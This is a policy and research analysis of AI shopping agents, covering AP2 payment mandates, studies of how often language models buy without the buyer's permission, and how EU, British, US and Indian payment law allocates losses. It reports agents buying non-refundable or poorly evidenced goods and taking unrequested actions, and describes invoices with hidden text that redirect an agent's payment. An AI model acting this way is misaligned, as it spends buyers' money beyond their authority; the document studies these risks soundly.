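AP2 can't directly check a limit such as "close to the main stage". It limits items with a list of product identifiers, so the agent would have to know the identifiers of suitable tickets before the sale opened. If the agent misread the seating plan, the buyer might sign a list that included the back row, and the signature would then prove that the buyer had permitted those seats.

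The budget limit would stop the overspending agent in EMVCo's grocery example, because the wallet rejects any payment that would take the running total over the limit. But in version 0.2 the budget covers the whole life of the mandate and doesn't reset each month, so a buyer who wanted to allow $300 a month would apparently need to sign a new mandate every month.

Version 0.2 defines the amount limit in cents, but one of its examples gives a limit of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one firm's software wrote $1,000 as 1000 and another's read that number in cents, the limit would shrink to $10. The opposite mistake would raise it to $100,000.

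None of the standard limits requires the goods to be returnable, though a sample order in the specification includes a 30-day return policy. The first version may have had such a limit. The docs.rs documentation for *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a third-party code library that seems to follow that version, includes one setting for requiring refundable goods and another for requiring the buyer to confirm the cart. Firms can define new limits if they also supply a rule for evaluating them. Such a rule would be easy to write for "refundable only" and very hard to write for "only if the reviews show that these shoes fit wide feet".

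A buyer's mandate can also be valid when the cart is not. In *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, Sfiris (2026) points out that a buyer may have authorised a spending limit, but the stock or return policy, for example, may have changed. Sfiris built software that checks such facts again just before payment, and it stopped all seven test orders whose details had changed since approval. Because Sfiris also designed the test cases, they show that the method can work but not how often real shops would need it. The paper also cites experiments in which malicious text misled agents about what to buy, even though signatures protected their AP2-style mandates.

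### How the other schemes compare

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is the standard that OpenAI and Stripe developed for Instant Checkout. Visa's scheme is its set of rules for registered providers of agent payments.

| Scheme | Limits | Who checks them | Approval of the finished order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, buyer present | One order and one payment | Merchant, wallet and processor | Required |
| AP2, buyer absent | Items, merchants, amount, dates and card | Merchant, wallet and processor | Optional, but the merchant or wallet can demand it |
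| Agentic Commerce Protocol, as used in Instant Checkout | A token for one amount at one merchant | The merchant's payment provider | Required by OpenAI |
| Visa's rules | Whatever matches the buyer's instruction | The registered provider of agent payments | Depends on the product and the buyer's settings |

The most important difference between AP2 and Visa's rules is who checks the agent's orders against the buyer's limits. Under AP2, the merchant and the wallet do, and neither has to be the agent's provider. Under Visa's rules, the provider enforces the limits on its own service, and it may earn more when more orders go through. Visa can discipline a registered provider that enforces the limits badly, but only after it learns of the problem.

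Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, may end up close to AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents the two as a common foundation for agents that pay within limits set in advance. PYMNTS reported that FIDO's payments working group will review both and develop them further.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared standard for dealings between agents, businesses and payment providers, uses AP2 mandates only when both the business and the agent's platform support them. A shop that finds the extra checks inconvenient can therefore leave them out.

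### Sixteen models and fifteen stand-in buyers

AP2's checks establish whether an agent stayed within its limits. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) examines whether the buyer would have wanted the agent to go ahead. The researchers work at ZOZO Research, part of a Japanese online fashion retailer.

They selected real shoppers who had repeatedly mentioned the same concern in Amazon clothing reviews, such as how shoes fit. For each shopper, they wrote a product card with the request, the information about that concern, the return policy, the stock, and the price compared with the shopper's limit. In the most favourable version, the product suited the shopper, the information answered the concern, the price was normal and the shopper could return the product. Other versions usually changed one thing, such as removing the information about fit or making the sale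 final. The researchers did the same for hotels, using concerns from Booking.com reviews. This produced 270 cases.

Fifteen people acted as the buyer. For each case, they chose the most they would let an agent do on its own: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. One person judged all 270 cases and the other fourteen judged 60 each, for a total of 1,110 judgments.

Even in the most favourable version, people withheld automatic purchase in 37 of the 63 judgments. In 33 of those they wanted the agent to confirm first, and in the other four they rejected the purchase. So a model that buys whenever everything looks good will go further than many people want.

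The sixteen models, from four companies, then acted as the shopping agent. Their instructions said the user wanted the purchase completed and didn't want to be contacted unless truly necessary. Shimizu and colleagues counted how often each model bought when the person hadn't allowed automatic purchase. They repeated the test after adding a short policy based on that person's own judgments, such as an instruction to confirm first when the goods can't be returned.

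| Model | Bought without permission, no policy | With the person's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The policy lowered the rate in all sixteen models, from a range of 39% to 87% without it to a range of 11% to 48% with it. But models also asked or declined instead of making 36% of the automatic purchases that people had allowed, up from 15% without the policy.

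In the figures without a policy, "without permission" usually means that the person wanted the agent to ask, and they might well have said yes. The models could not know when each person wanted to be asked, and their instructions pushed them to finish the purchase. The figures with a policy are more worrying because the models had been told the person's rules. The researchers had derived those rules from the same cases, so the test was easier than following a policy in new situations.

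By default, GPT-5.5 overstepped as often as GPT-5 in the table, and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both newer models followed a stated policy better than their predecessors. The study didn't include the more capable models now available. If they follow policies better still, written policies will become more useful, though a provider would still have to ask buyers for them.

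### What a price cap misses

The models almost always respected an explicit price limit. When Shimizu and colleagues priced an otherwise suitable product 20% above the buyer's stated limit, the models bought it in 0.4% of cases. Even the models that always bought below the limit stopped buying when the price exceeded it.

The agents respected little else as reliably. The researchers varied the buyer's standing instruction in five steps, from buying only when certain to just buying the best match.

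| Problem with the purchase | Bought under the most cautious instruction | Bought under the most permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or conflicting information, clothes | 0% | 40% |
| Missing or conflicting information, hotels | 2% | 41% |
| No returns, clothes | 8% | 83% |
| No refund, hotels | 19% | 90% |

In 60% of the purchases with missing or conflicting information, the model had reported the problem and bought anyway. Models also bought 89% of products that didn't match the buyer's taste. Under the neutral and permissive instructions, price made almost no difference to whether models bought, provided it was below the limit, so an agent with a $100 limit would have been about as likely to spend $90 as $12.

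A price cap therefore guards mainly against an error that these models seldom made. It is still worth having, because Shimizu and colleagues tested only honest product cards, and a wallet can refuse a payment over the cap even if a thief or a malicious web page has taken control of the agent. But an agent sent to buy concert tickets for under $1,000 could spend $960 on non-refundable seats with no information about the view, and AP2's amount limit would allow the payment.

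The results suggest that AP2 was wrong to leave out a limit on refundability. Models ignored a no-returns policy more often than any other problem in the table, and the stand-in buyers agreed more about returns than about any other factor. A merchant's software could also check a return policy as easily as a price. Buying only refundable goods would let buyers undo the mistakes they noticed, though it wouldn't prevent mistakes.

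### A second model that checks the evidence

Missing information needs a different kind of check, because a fixed rule can't determine whether reviews answer a buyer's concern. Shimizu and colleagues had a separate, cheaper model read the product information before each purchase. If the information didn't resolve the concern, the agent had to ask the buyer first.

This check stopped every automatic purchase with missing or conflicting information, for all sixteen models and all five instructions. It used a separate model, and would have caught only 60% of these purchases if it had relied on the buying agent's own report about the evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 confirmations, while asking before every purchase would have produced 657.

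The saving looks better than it is, because the check leaves out every other reason for asking. In the most favourable version, it added no confirmations even though 59% of judgments had withheld automatic purchase, so people probably wanted some of the 476 confirmations it avoided. The test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers had deliberately removed the information from some cards, while a real product page may have a vague answer somewhere among 400 reviews.

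The same limits apply to the study as a whole. The annotators were imagining someone else's purchase with no money at stake, and the fourteen recruits came from the researchers' professional and academic network. Two of the fifteen annotators helped write the paper, though leaving them out didn't change the main results. The product cards were short and synthetic. When the researchers put the information into longer, shop-like web pages, five models showed a similar but slightly weaker tendency to hold back when evidence was missing. So the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in real shops, but the contrast between price and everything else is large enough to take seriously.

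### Learning one buyer's line

The annotators disagreed a good deal, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So a provider can't find a single default that suits most buyers.

Part of the disagreement reflected consistent differences between people. Given 30 to 40 of a person's judgments, a simple statistical model correctly predicted whether they would allow automatic purchase in new cases about 79% of the time for the median annotator. This is modestly better than always predicting that they wouldn't, which would have been right roughly two-thirds of the time, since the annotators allowed automatic purchase in about a quarter of clothing cases and half of hotel cases. The predictions didn't carry over between clothes and hotels for the one annotator on whom the researchers tested this.

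An agent could collect similar data by confirming a buyer's first few dozen purchases in a category. Collecting this data is a better reason for early confirmations than building trust. An ordinary approval shows only that the buyer wanted the item, so the agent would also have to ask whether the buyer had wanted to be consulted.

### How many people want to skip the approval

The consultancy Accenture questioned 25,590 people online in January 2026 for *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey on delegating purchases. It is evidently the source of Mastercard's figure of 9% who would let an agent choose and pay alone. In the survey, 74% would let an agent carry out routine tasks such as reordering or arranging a return, and 32% would let it choose a product if they approved the payment.

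People were most open to autonomous purchases of recurring services such as insurance and utilities, at 12.5%, and least open to those of travel, at 7%. Nearly a third said that trying it with cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable. Accenture, which advises companies on selling through agents, emphasises in its report that 74% of people would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to buy for them. That is hard to reconcile with the 9%, and suggests that people answer more favourably when asked about trust than when asked about payment.

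Gartner (2026) similarly concluded that consumers want help comparing prices and finding deals but want to make the final decision themselves. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that few people were comfortable with some autonomous payment, and that they mostly limited it to routine or cheap purchases, or to purchases under strict preset rules. Forrester also found that consumers expect the AI platform to take responsibility for an agent's mistakes.

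The stand-in buyers in Shimizu and colleagues' study were much more permissive, allowing automatic purchase in 41% of judgments on the most favourable cases. They also gave agents more freedom with hotels than with clothes, although travel came last in Accenture's survey. The samples are too different for a close comparison, but one plausible reason is that the stand-in buyers could see a particular product, its price and its return policy. People may be more willing to permit a purchase they can picture than a whole category of purchases. If so, they should accept a narrow mandate for two concert tickets, which is also safer, more readily than a general budget.

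### Rules written in advance against approval each time

Yan tested whether rules that people write themselves control an agent better than approving each action. The 113 participants, all US residents who worked outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

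One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
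|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model screened actions first | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. In 114 of the 140 rules, participants chose "ask", which left the decision for later. They then approved most of what the agent asked for, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling well in control.

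It is less clear why the people with rules approved more. People who chose "never" didn't see the prompts, which would leave a more permissive group to answer them. But this can explain little of the difference for spending, because 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it, and 19 of those 31 approved the travel insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, against 35% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people assumed that a request that had passed their own rules was more likely to be reasonable, though the study wasn't designed to test this.

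Yan's result is weaker evidence against mandates than it first appears. The study's rules covered four broad categories and didn't specify amounts, sellers or dates. "Never spend money" would have blocked a taxi that the participant needed, so "ask" was a sensible answer. A mandate to spend up to $1,000 at one ticket seller settles much more in advance. Participants also had no money at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the group that approved everything allowed.

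In the group with a screening model, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. This suggests a weakness in Shimizu and colleagues' evidence check, because a check that turns a doubtful purchase into a question still depends on how the buyer answers. The prompts in Yan's study described the action without saying why anyone might object to it. A prompt that included a reason, such as "the reviews don't mention whether these fit wide feet", might work better.

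### Whether people read the prompts

A common argument for fewer confirmations is that people stop reading them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, warns that users will face thousands of authorisation requests and approve them by reflex, but it gives no measurements of this. Yan cites older research in which Android users overlooked or misunderstood the permissions that apps requested. Those permissions, however, described what an app might do, while a purchase prompt can show a product and a price.

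Yan didn't measure reading directly either, but the results suggest that people did read the prompts. People who saw all 18 prompts approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. Someone tapping "allow" without reading would have approved both kinds equally often. People in this group spent about eight seconds on each prompt, enough to read a sentence. The group that saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of unrequested actions, the opposite of what one would expect from approval fatigue.

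Those people were new to the task, and Yan paid them $10 for about 11 minutes, so we can infer very little from them about someone approving a hundredth grocery order while making dinner. Fatigue probably sets in when nearly every request is fine, as it would be with a good agent. A convincing test would follow buyers through several months of real orders, occasionally put a wrong item in the basket, and count how many buyers noticed it before approving the order.

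## How payment law treats a purchase made by an agent

Suppose a buyer has approved by fingerprint a standing authorisation that lets an agent replace household goods for up to 150 euros, pounds or dollars each. The vacuum cleaner breaks, and the agent orders a new one for 140. It arrives on time and matches its description, but it needs disposable bags, which the buyer hates. Nobody has committed fraud, and the price was under the cap.

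Legislators in the EU, Britain and the United States wrote their payment laws mainly to deal with theft and bank errors. In all three places, the buyer probably can't make the bank refund this order. The case is harder if the buyer had told the agent "bagless only" and the agent ignored that instruction. The agent then had no permission to buy this machine, but the bank saw the same valid payment.

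| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer authorise the order? | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| If the agent ignored "bagless only" | Unsettled | Unsettled | Buyer probably still pays |
| Must the bank authenticate the buyer for each order? | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Yes, for now, with similar exemptions | No |
| Can the buyer return it without a reason? | Usually, within 14 days | Usually, within 14 days | Only if the shop allows it |

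### The European Union

PSD2, the EU's current payments directive, lets a customer consent to a single payment or to a series of payments. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) concludes that a bank's contract can generally provide for a customer to consent in advance to a series of payments by an agent. The vacuum cleaner order would then be authorised, and the bank would owe no refund. The buyer also couldn't use the right to reclaim an unexpectedly high charge, because they had agreed to up to €150.

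If the agent ignored "bagless only", the answer depends on what the buyer consented to. Another law firm, Ashurst, finds it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. The bank can produce the mandate that the buyer approved, but the agent's provider holds the record of the instruction, as with the unwanted shirt. A bank that never received the instruction could argue that the instruction limited only the agent, not the buyer's consent to pay.

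Firms could perform strong customer authentication (SCA) once, when the buyer sets up the mandate, and treat later orders as merchant-initiated transactions, which fall outside the SCA requirement. Alternatively, they could perform it for every order unless an exemption applies. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* discusses a single check at the start, but it remains unsettled whether that is enough.

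An agent's purchase probably won't count as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) under the EU's new Payment Services Regulation. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the customer, not the merchant, triggers the payment by saying "buy me this". An MIT also requires the customer to give a mandate to the merchant under an agreement between them, whereas a customer using an agent usually gives the mandate to the agent. Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, also conclude that payments by agents aren't equivalent to MITs.

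Berryman's point about who triggers the payment is less convincing if the agent notices the breakage and orders a replacement without being asked. But the mandate still wouldn't be with the shop, because the agent picked the shop after the mandate was given. Berryman is a payments practitioner, not a regulator, and the European Banking Authority doesn't appear to have ruled on agents.

A buyer could still give a standing mandate to one merchant, such as a particular electrical shop that charges for replacements, with SCA when the mandate is set up. The buyer couldn't authorise an agent to shop around on the same terms. An agent's provider might try to avoid this limit by becoming the seller, buying the vacuum cleaner itself and charging the buyer under a mandate made out to the provider. A regulator might not accept that, since the order could still start with the buyer's request. If the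 regulator did accept it, the provider would at least take on a seller's duties, including refunds.

Firms could also mislabel the payments. Berryman notes that a 3-D Secure request can carry a code for "other payment", but the code records only what the sender claims. Berryman asks card issuers whether agents' purchases already reach them flagged as merchant-initiated, but gives no figures.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the EU has no special regime for agents, so the ordinary authentication rules apply. A payment provider with a low enough fraud rate can use the exemption for low-risk payments, so the buyer might never see a prompt for the vacuum cleaner. If a prompt did appear, it wouldn't have to name the vacuum cleaner's model. EU law therefore comes much closer to requiring authentication for each agent purchase than to requiring confirmation.

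In *Agentic Payments* (2026), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, expects that limits such as spending caps will constrain agents in practice, much like a direct debit mandate. The comparison holds for the limits but not for refunds, because the unconditional right to reclaim a direct debit doesn't cover card payments.

An agent's provider may also need a licence. Grabowski and Costea find that software that starts payments directly from a bank account may count as a payment initiation service, which PSD2 regulates. They also want the EU to classify agent payments as a high-risk use under its AI Act. High-risk systems must allow for human oversight, so the classification could restore some human control, though not necessarily a confirmation for each order.

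The buyer's best remedy comes from consumer law. In the EU and Britain, people can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel stays or concerts on fixed dates, or food that spoils. A buyer can therefore return a vacuum cleaner, but not the concert tickets or rebooked flights that people might most want an agent to buy while they are busy.

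### Britain

British law still follows PSD2 on this point, so the bank's position is similar. The payer can consent in advance and doesn't have to approve every payment, as Arzu Abbasova explains in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London security think tank. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects disputes about an agent's authority to depend on the rules on consent, the payer's duty to follow the issuer's terms, and liability for unauthorised payments. A bank's terms could therefore matter a good deal, for example if they forbid customers to share login details with an agent.

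Abbasova argues that some agent payments fall between Britain's two refund regimes. Suppose a small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. The bank can argue that the business authorised the agent to pay invoices, so the refund rules for unauthorised payments don't apply. The other regime covers bank transfers that a fraudster manipulates a customer into making, but here the fraudster manipulated the customer's software, and it is unclear from the rules whether that counts.

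Treating deception of the agent as deception of its user could close the gap. Under the scheme for manipulated customers, the sending and receiving firms split the refund equally, up to £85,000, according to Freshfields. Freshfields warns that a similar scheme for agents could expose payment firms to large losses, because agents can authorise payments so quickly. The company that built the agent would not contribute to the refund, even though it is often best placed to prevent the mistake. The scheme also would not help the buyer of the vacuum cleaner, because that case involves no fraudster.

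In its July 2026 consultation, the UK government asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. It acknowledged that the existing regulations predate AI, and listed removing "payment friction" among the benefits of agent payments. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government described uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption in its AI plan for financial services. Pinsent Masons reports that the government wants industry to lead on standards but is open to legislating.

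The FCA, which will write Britain's replacement for the SCA rules, said in March 2026 that it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). It published its expectations in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026).

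According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do and how customers can get help. Firms should also consider whether it is appropriate to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities this could create. A regulated firm stays responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplied its AI. A technology provider may also need authorisation, depending on what its agent does.

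These expectations require firms to consider cases like the vacuum cleaner purchase but don't decide who pays for it. They may also encourage a cautious bank to refuse all payments by agents, which would protect its customers from mistakes but deprive them of useful agents. The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2025), had already complained that expectations about keeping a human in the loop were unclear. Albu's account suggests that they are still unclear, because the FCA doesn't set out which payments a person must confirm.

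### The United States

American law treats debit and credit cards differently. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a bank account. Under Regulation E, which implements the Act, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone the card or login, that person's payments do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it.

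The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that consumers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association represents banks, which would otherwise have to pay, but its reading follows the regulation closely. If the agent is simply the buyer's tool, the buyer arguably made the payment, and if the agent's provider counts as another person, the buyer gave that person access. The instruction "bagless only" probably wouldn't help the buyer in either case, and a buyer who keeps the machine has also received some benefit.

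A one-time card number may not change this, because the buyer has still given the agent a way to pay from the account. It does limit how much the agent can spend.

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's behaviour gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for them. An agent with a valid payment token looks authorised to the shop and the issuer, whatever the buyer told it privately. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that weren't delivered as agreed, but that doesn't apply if the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered.

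For both kinds of card, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorised, and a signed mandate would help it do so. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the card networks go beyond federal law by promising that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised transactions. That promise depends on what counts as unauthorised, and Visa's rules for agents make the cardholder responsible for what the agent does.

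No general US law requires authentication or confirmation for each purchase. The FTC expects informed consent before a charge, but one clear consent can also cover later charges. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association found that federal regulators had issued no guidance specific to payments by consumers' agents, and it thought quick government action unlikely. It suggested that industry consider private rules covering everyone involved, including agent developers. Card networks could write such rules faster than Congress could, though the firms that fund the rules would have a say in what they require.

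### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It would give people the right to delegate online shopping and similar activities to an agent, and would require large platforms to give registered agents access on the same terms as users. A shopping platform covered by the bill couldn't simply exclude other companies' agents, as Amazon does now.

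The bill would also impose duties on agents and, in effect, their providers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, they would have to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keep auditable records. Users couldn't waive these duties. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) described the June draft as creating a duty of loyalty to the user. An agent that ignored "bagless only" would probably breach the duty to follow instructions. Even without that instruction, the buyer might argue that they expected a bagless model, though an agent can hardly meet an expectation it can't know about.

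Providers would register with the FTC, which could remove those that broke the rules from the register and seek potentially large penalties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for limited, verifiable and revocable consent. Signed mandates are meant to provide something close to this kind of consent.

But the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent that is told to "book a good hotel in New York" and chooses one far more expensive than the user expected. The FTC might eventually penalise the provider, but a penalty wouldn't determine whether the bank should refund the room.

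The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it in July. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

### India

India started from a stricter rule. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has required a second authentication factor for domestic online card payments since 2009. In 2019 it began letting merchants take recurring card payments without repeating this check, provided the customer passed it when setting up the mandate. The card issuer must also notify the customer at least 24 hours before each charge, so that they can stop it.

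At first, this applied only to charges up to ₹2,000, about $28 at the time. The central bank raised the limit to ₹5,000 in 2021 and ₹15,000 in June 2022, seven and a half times the original level in under three years. In December 2023 it allowed ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. A regulator can loosen a cap this much without abolishing the rule, although here the advance notice gave customers some protection as the limit rose.

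India has also tested agent payments from reserved funds. In October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's instant payment system UPI, announced a pilot with OpenAI and the payment firm Razorpay for purchases in ChatGPT. A customer can set aside money in their bank account for a merchant, authenticate once, and let later purchases draw on it. The reserve limits how much the customer can lose even if the agent malfunctions, but the agent could still buy the wrong product.

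### Asking every time, or only above a cap

The simplest new rule would require the buyer to confirm every purchase an agent makes. It would be popular with cautious customers. IT Finanzmagazin's *94 Prozent wollen Banktransaktionen von KI-Agenten selbst freigeben* (2026) reports a survey in which 94% of Europeans wanted to approve an agent's bank transactions themselves. A prompt with a picture and a short description might also stop the vacuum cleaner order, if it mentioned the bags.

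Agent providers would press hardest to weaken this rule, because it prevents them from selling unattended purchases. They would probably ask for exemptions, as payment firms did with SCA, and could point to real cases of people missing a bargain while asleep. They could also keep the rule but stretch one confirmation to cover a week's orders instead of a single order. The rule would need to define a purchase as a specific set of goods at a specific total, and require the confirmation request to reach the buyer somewhere the agent can't answer it.

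A cap would remove many prompts by requiring confirmation only for larger purchases, but the right level is hard to choose. Meta said that purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). A $50 cap might require confirmation for most Muse purchases, although a few expensive orders could be pulling the average up. The vacuum cleaner would need confirmation under a $50 cap but not under a $200 one.

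Merchants and payment firms would press to raise the cap, citing inflation and low fraud. The British contactless limit and India's limit on recurring payments are precedents. An agent could avoid a $50 cap by splitting a $120 order into three of $40, so the rule would also need a cumulative cap, like Europe's for small card payments. Firms would probably object most to the cumulative cap, because it would bring back confirmation prompts even when every order is small.

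### A waiver for agents with few errors

A regulator could let a provider skip confirmation as long as its agents make few mistakes, rather than setting a fixed cap. Europe's exemption for low-risk payments similarly depends on fraud rates.

Mistakes are difficult to measure. Suppose a regulator waives confirmation for providers whose customers report no more than 0.5% of orders as unwanted. Suppose also that one provider's agents place a million orders in a quarter, and that buyers are much less likely to report a small mistake than a large one.

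| Order size | Orders | Unwanted | Reported | Paid for unwanted orders nobody reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average $10 | 600,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 | $108,000 |
| Average $50 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | $90,000 |
| Average $200 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | $40,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 3,200 | $238,000 |

The provider keeps its waiver because the reported rate of mistakes is 0.32%, although the true rate is 1.6%, more than three times the limit. Three-quarters of the mistakes are in the cheapest orders, where buyers report only one mistake in ten.

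A provider under pressure could lower its reported rate without improving its agents. If it made the complaint form so tedious that half the complainants gave up, the rate would fall to 0.16%. It could also ask to include purchases that buyers had confirmed. Adding a million of those, with 200 complaints among them, would lower the original 0.32% to 0.17%. Or it could argue that an order counts as a mistake only if it broke a recorded instruction, which would exclude the vacuum cleaner when the buyer never mentioned bags.

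The regulator could avoid much of this by asking buyers directly. If it picked 2,000 of the provider's unconfirmed orders at random and asked each buyer whether they had wanted the item, it would expect to find about 32 unwanted orders, compared with 10 for a provider at the limit. The count would usually fall between about 21 and 43, so the survey would almost always show that this provider is over the limit. Some buyers won't reply, and annoyed ones may reply more often, so the regulator would have to follow up with people who didn't answer the first request. It should also run the survey itself, since a provider could choose wording or timing that lowers the count.

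Even in an accurate error rate, a $10 mistake counts the same as a $200 one. A regulator could set separate limits for different order sizes, or measure the money spent on unwanted goods. Providers with many cheap orders would prefer to measure money, while those selling flights and hotels would prefer to count orders.

### Making the agent's provider pay

Another option is to let providers decide when to ask for confirmation, but make them refund unwanted purchases. UK Finance wants regulators to consider the responsibility of technology companies, though its example is people using agents to commit fraud. Freshfields suggests that financial firms could share the risk with agent developers by contract.

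A duty to refund unwanted orders could give the provider a reason to ask for confirmation even when few orders are unwanted. Suppose the provider earns a 4% commission, or $4 on a $100 order, and a confirmation makes 3% of buyers give up. Asking then costs the provider an average of 12 cents per order. If the provider must refund the full $100 whenever a buyer reports an unwanted order, and a third of buyers who receive one report it, preventing an unwanted order saves the provider about $30 on average. The provider therefore gains from asking once about 0.4% of orders are unwanted. The shop in the earlier example, with its larger margin and smaller losses, didn't gain until 4.15% were unwanted.

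The shop and its buyers, taken together, began to benefit from confirmation at about 0.68%, so full liability might make providers ask for confirmation slightly too often. That seems a much smaller problem than asking too rarely, and providers could reduce it by building agents that make fewer mistakes.

Providers would have the most reason to weaken this rule. They could write terms that make the customer responsible, or argue that the agent had followed its instructions. Banks have a similar incentive. Regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). A rule on provider liability would therefore have to override contracts, as the AI AGENT Act would for the duties it imposes.

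Providers could also fairly object that some buyers would blame the agent for purchases they later regretted. Requiring buyers to return the goods would deter many false claims about a vacuum cleaner, but not about a concert they had already attended. A new provider might also lack the money to pay. Regulators could require insurance, which large providers could afford more easily than small ones.

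### Time to cancel

A cancellation period lets the agent buy at once and gives the buyer time to undo the order. Buyers in the EU and Britain have 14 days to cancel orders for most goods, and since June 2026 EU law has required online shops to provide a cancellation function on their websites. Extending the right to American purchases would help in the vacuum cleaner case without adding a step to the checkout.

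Merchants would push to narrow the right to return a purchase, since they pay for much of the handling and may not be able to resell an opened machine at full price. They could ask for more exceptions, charge for returns or offer a small discount on final sales. An agent looking for the lowest price might accept that discount, especially as the models Shimizu and colleagues tested often ignored no-returns policies. A rule could require the buyer to confirm any purchase they can't return.

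A shorter delay before shipping, like the one in Amazon's one-click patent, would be cheaper because a cancelled order never leaves the warehouse. Merchants that compete on delivery speed would resist a longer wait, and airlines and ticket sellers would object to holding a seat for a buyer who might cancel. Buyers also have to read the notification in time. Someone who let an agent shop because they were on a plane might land after the hour for cancelling had passed.
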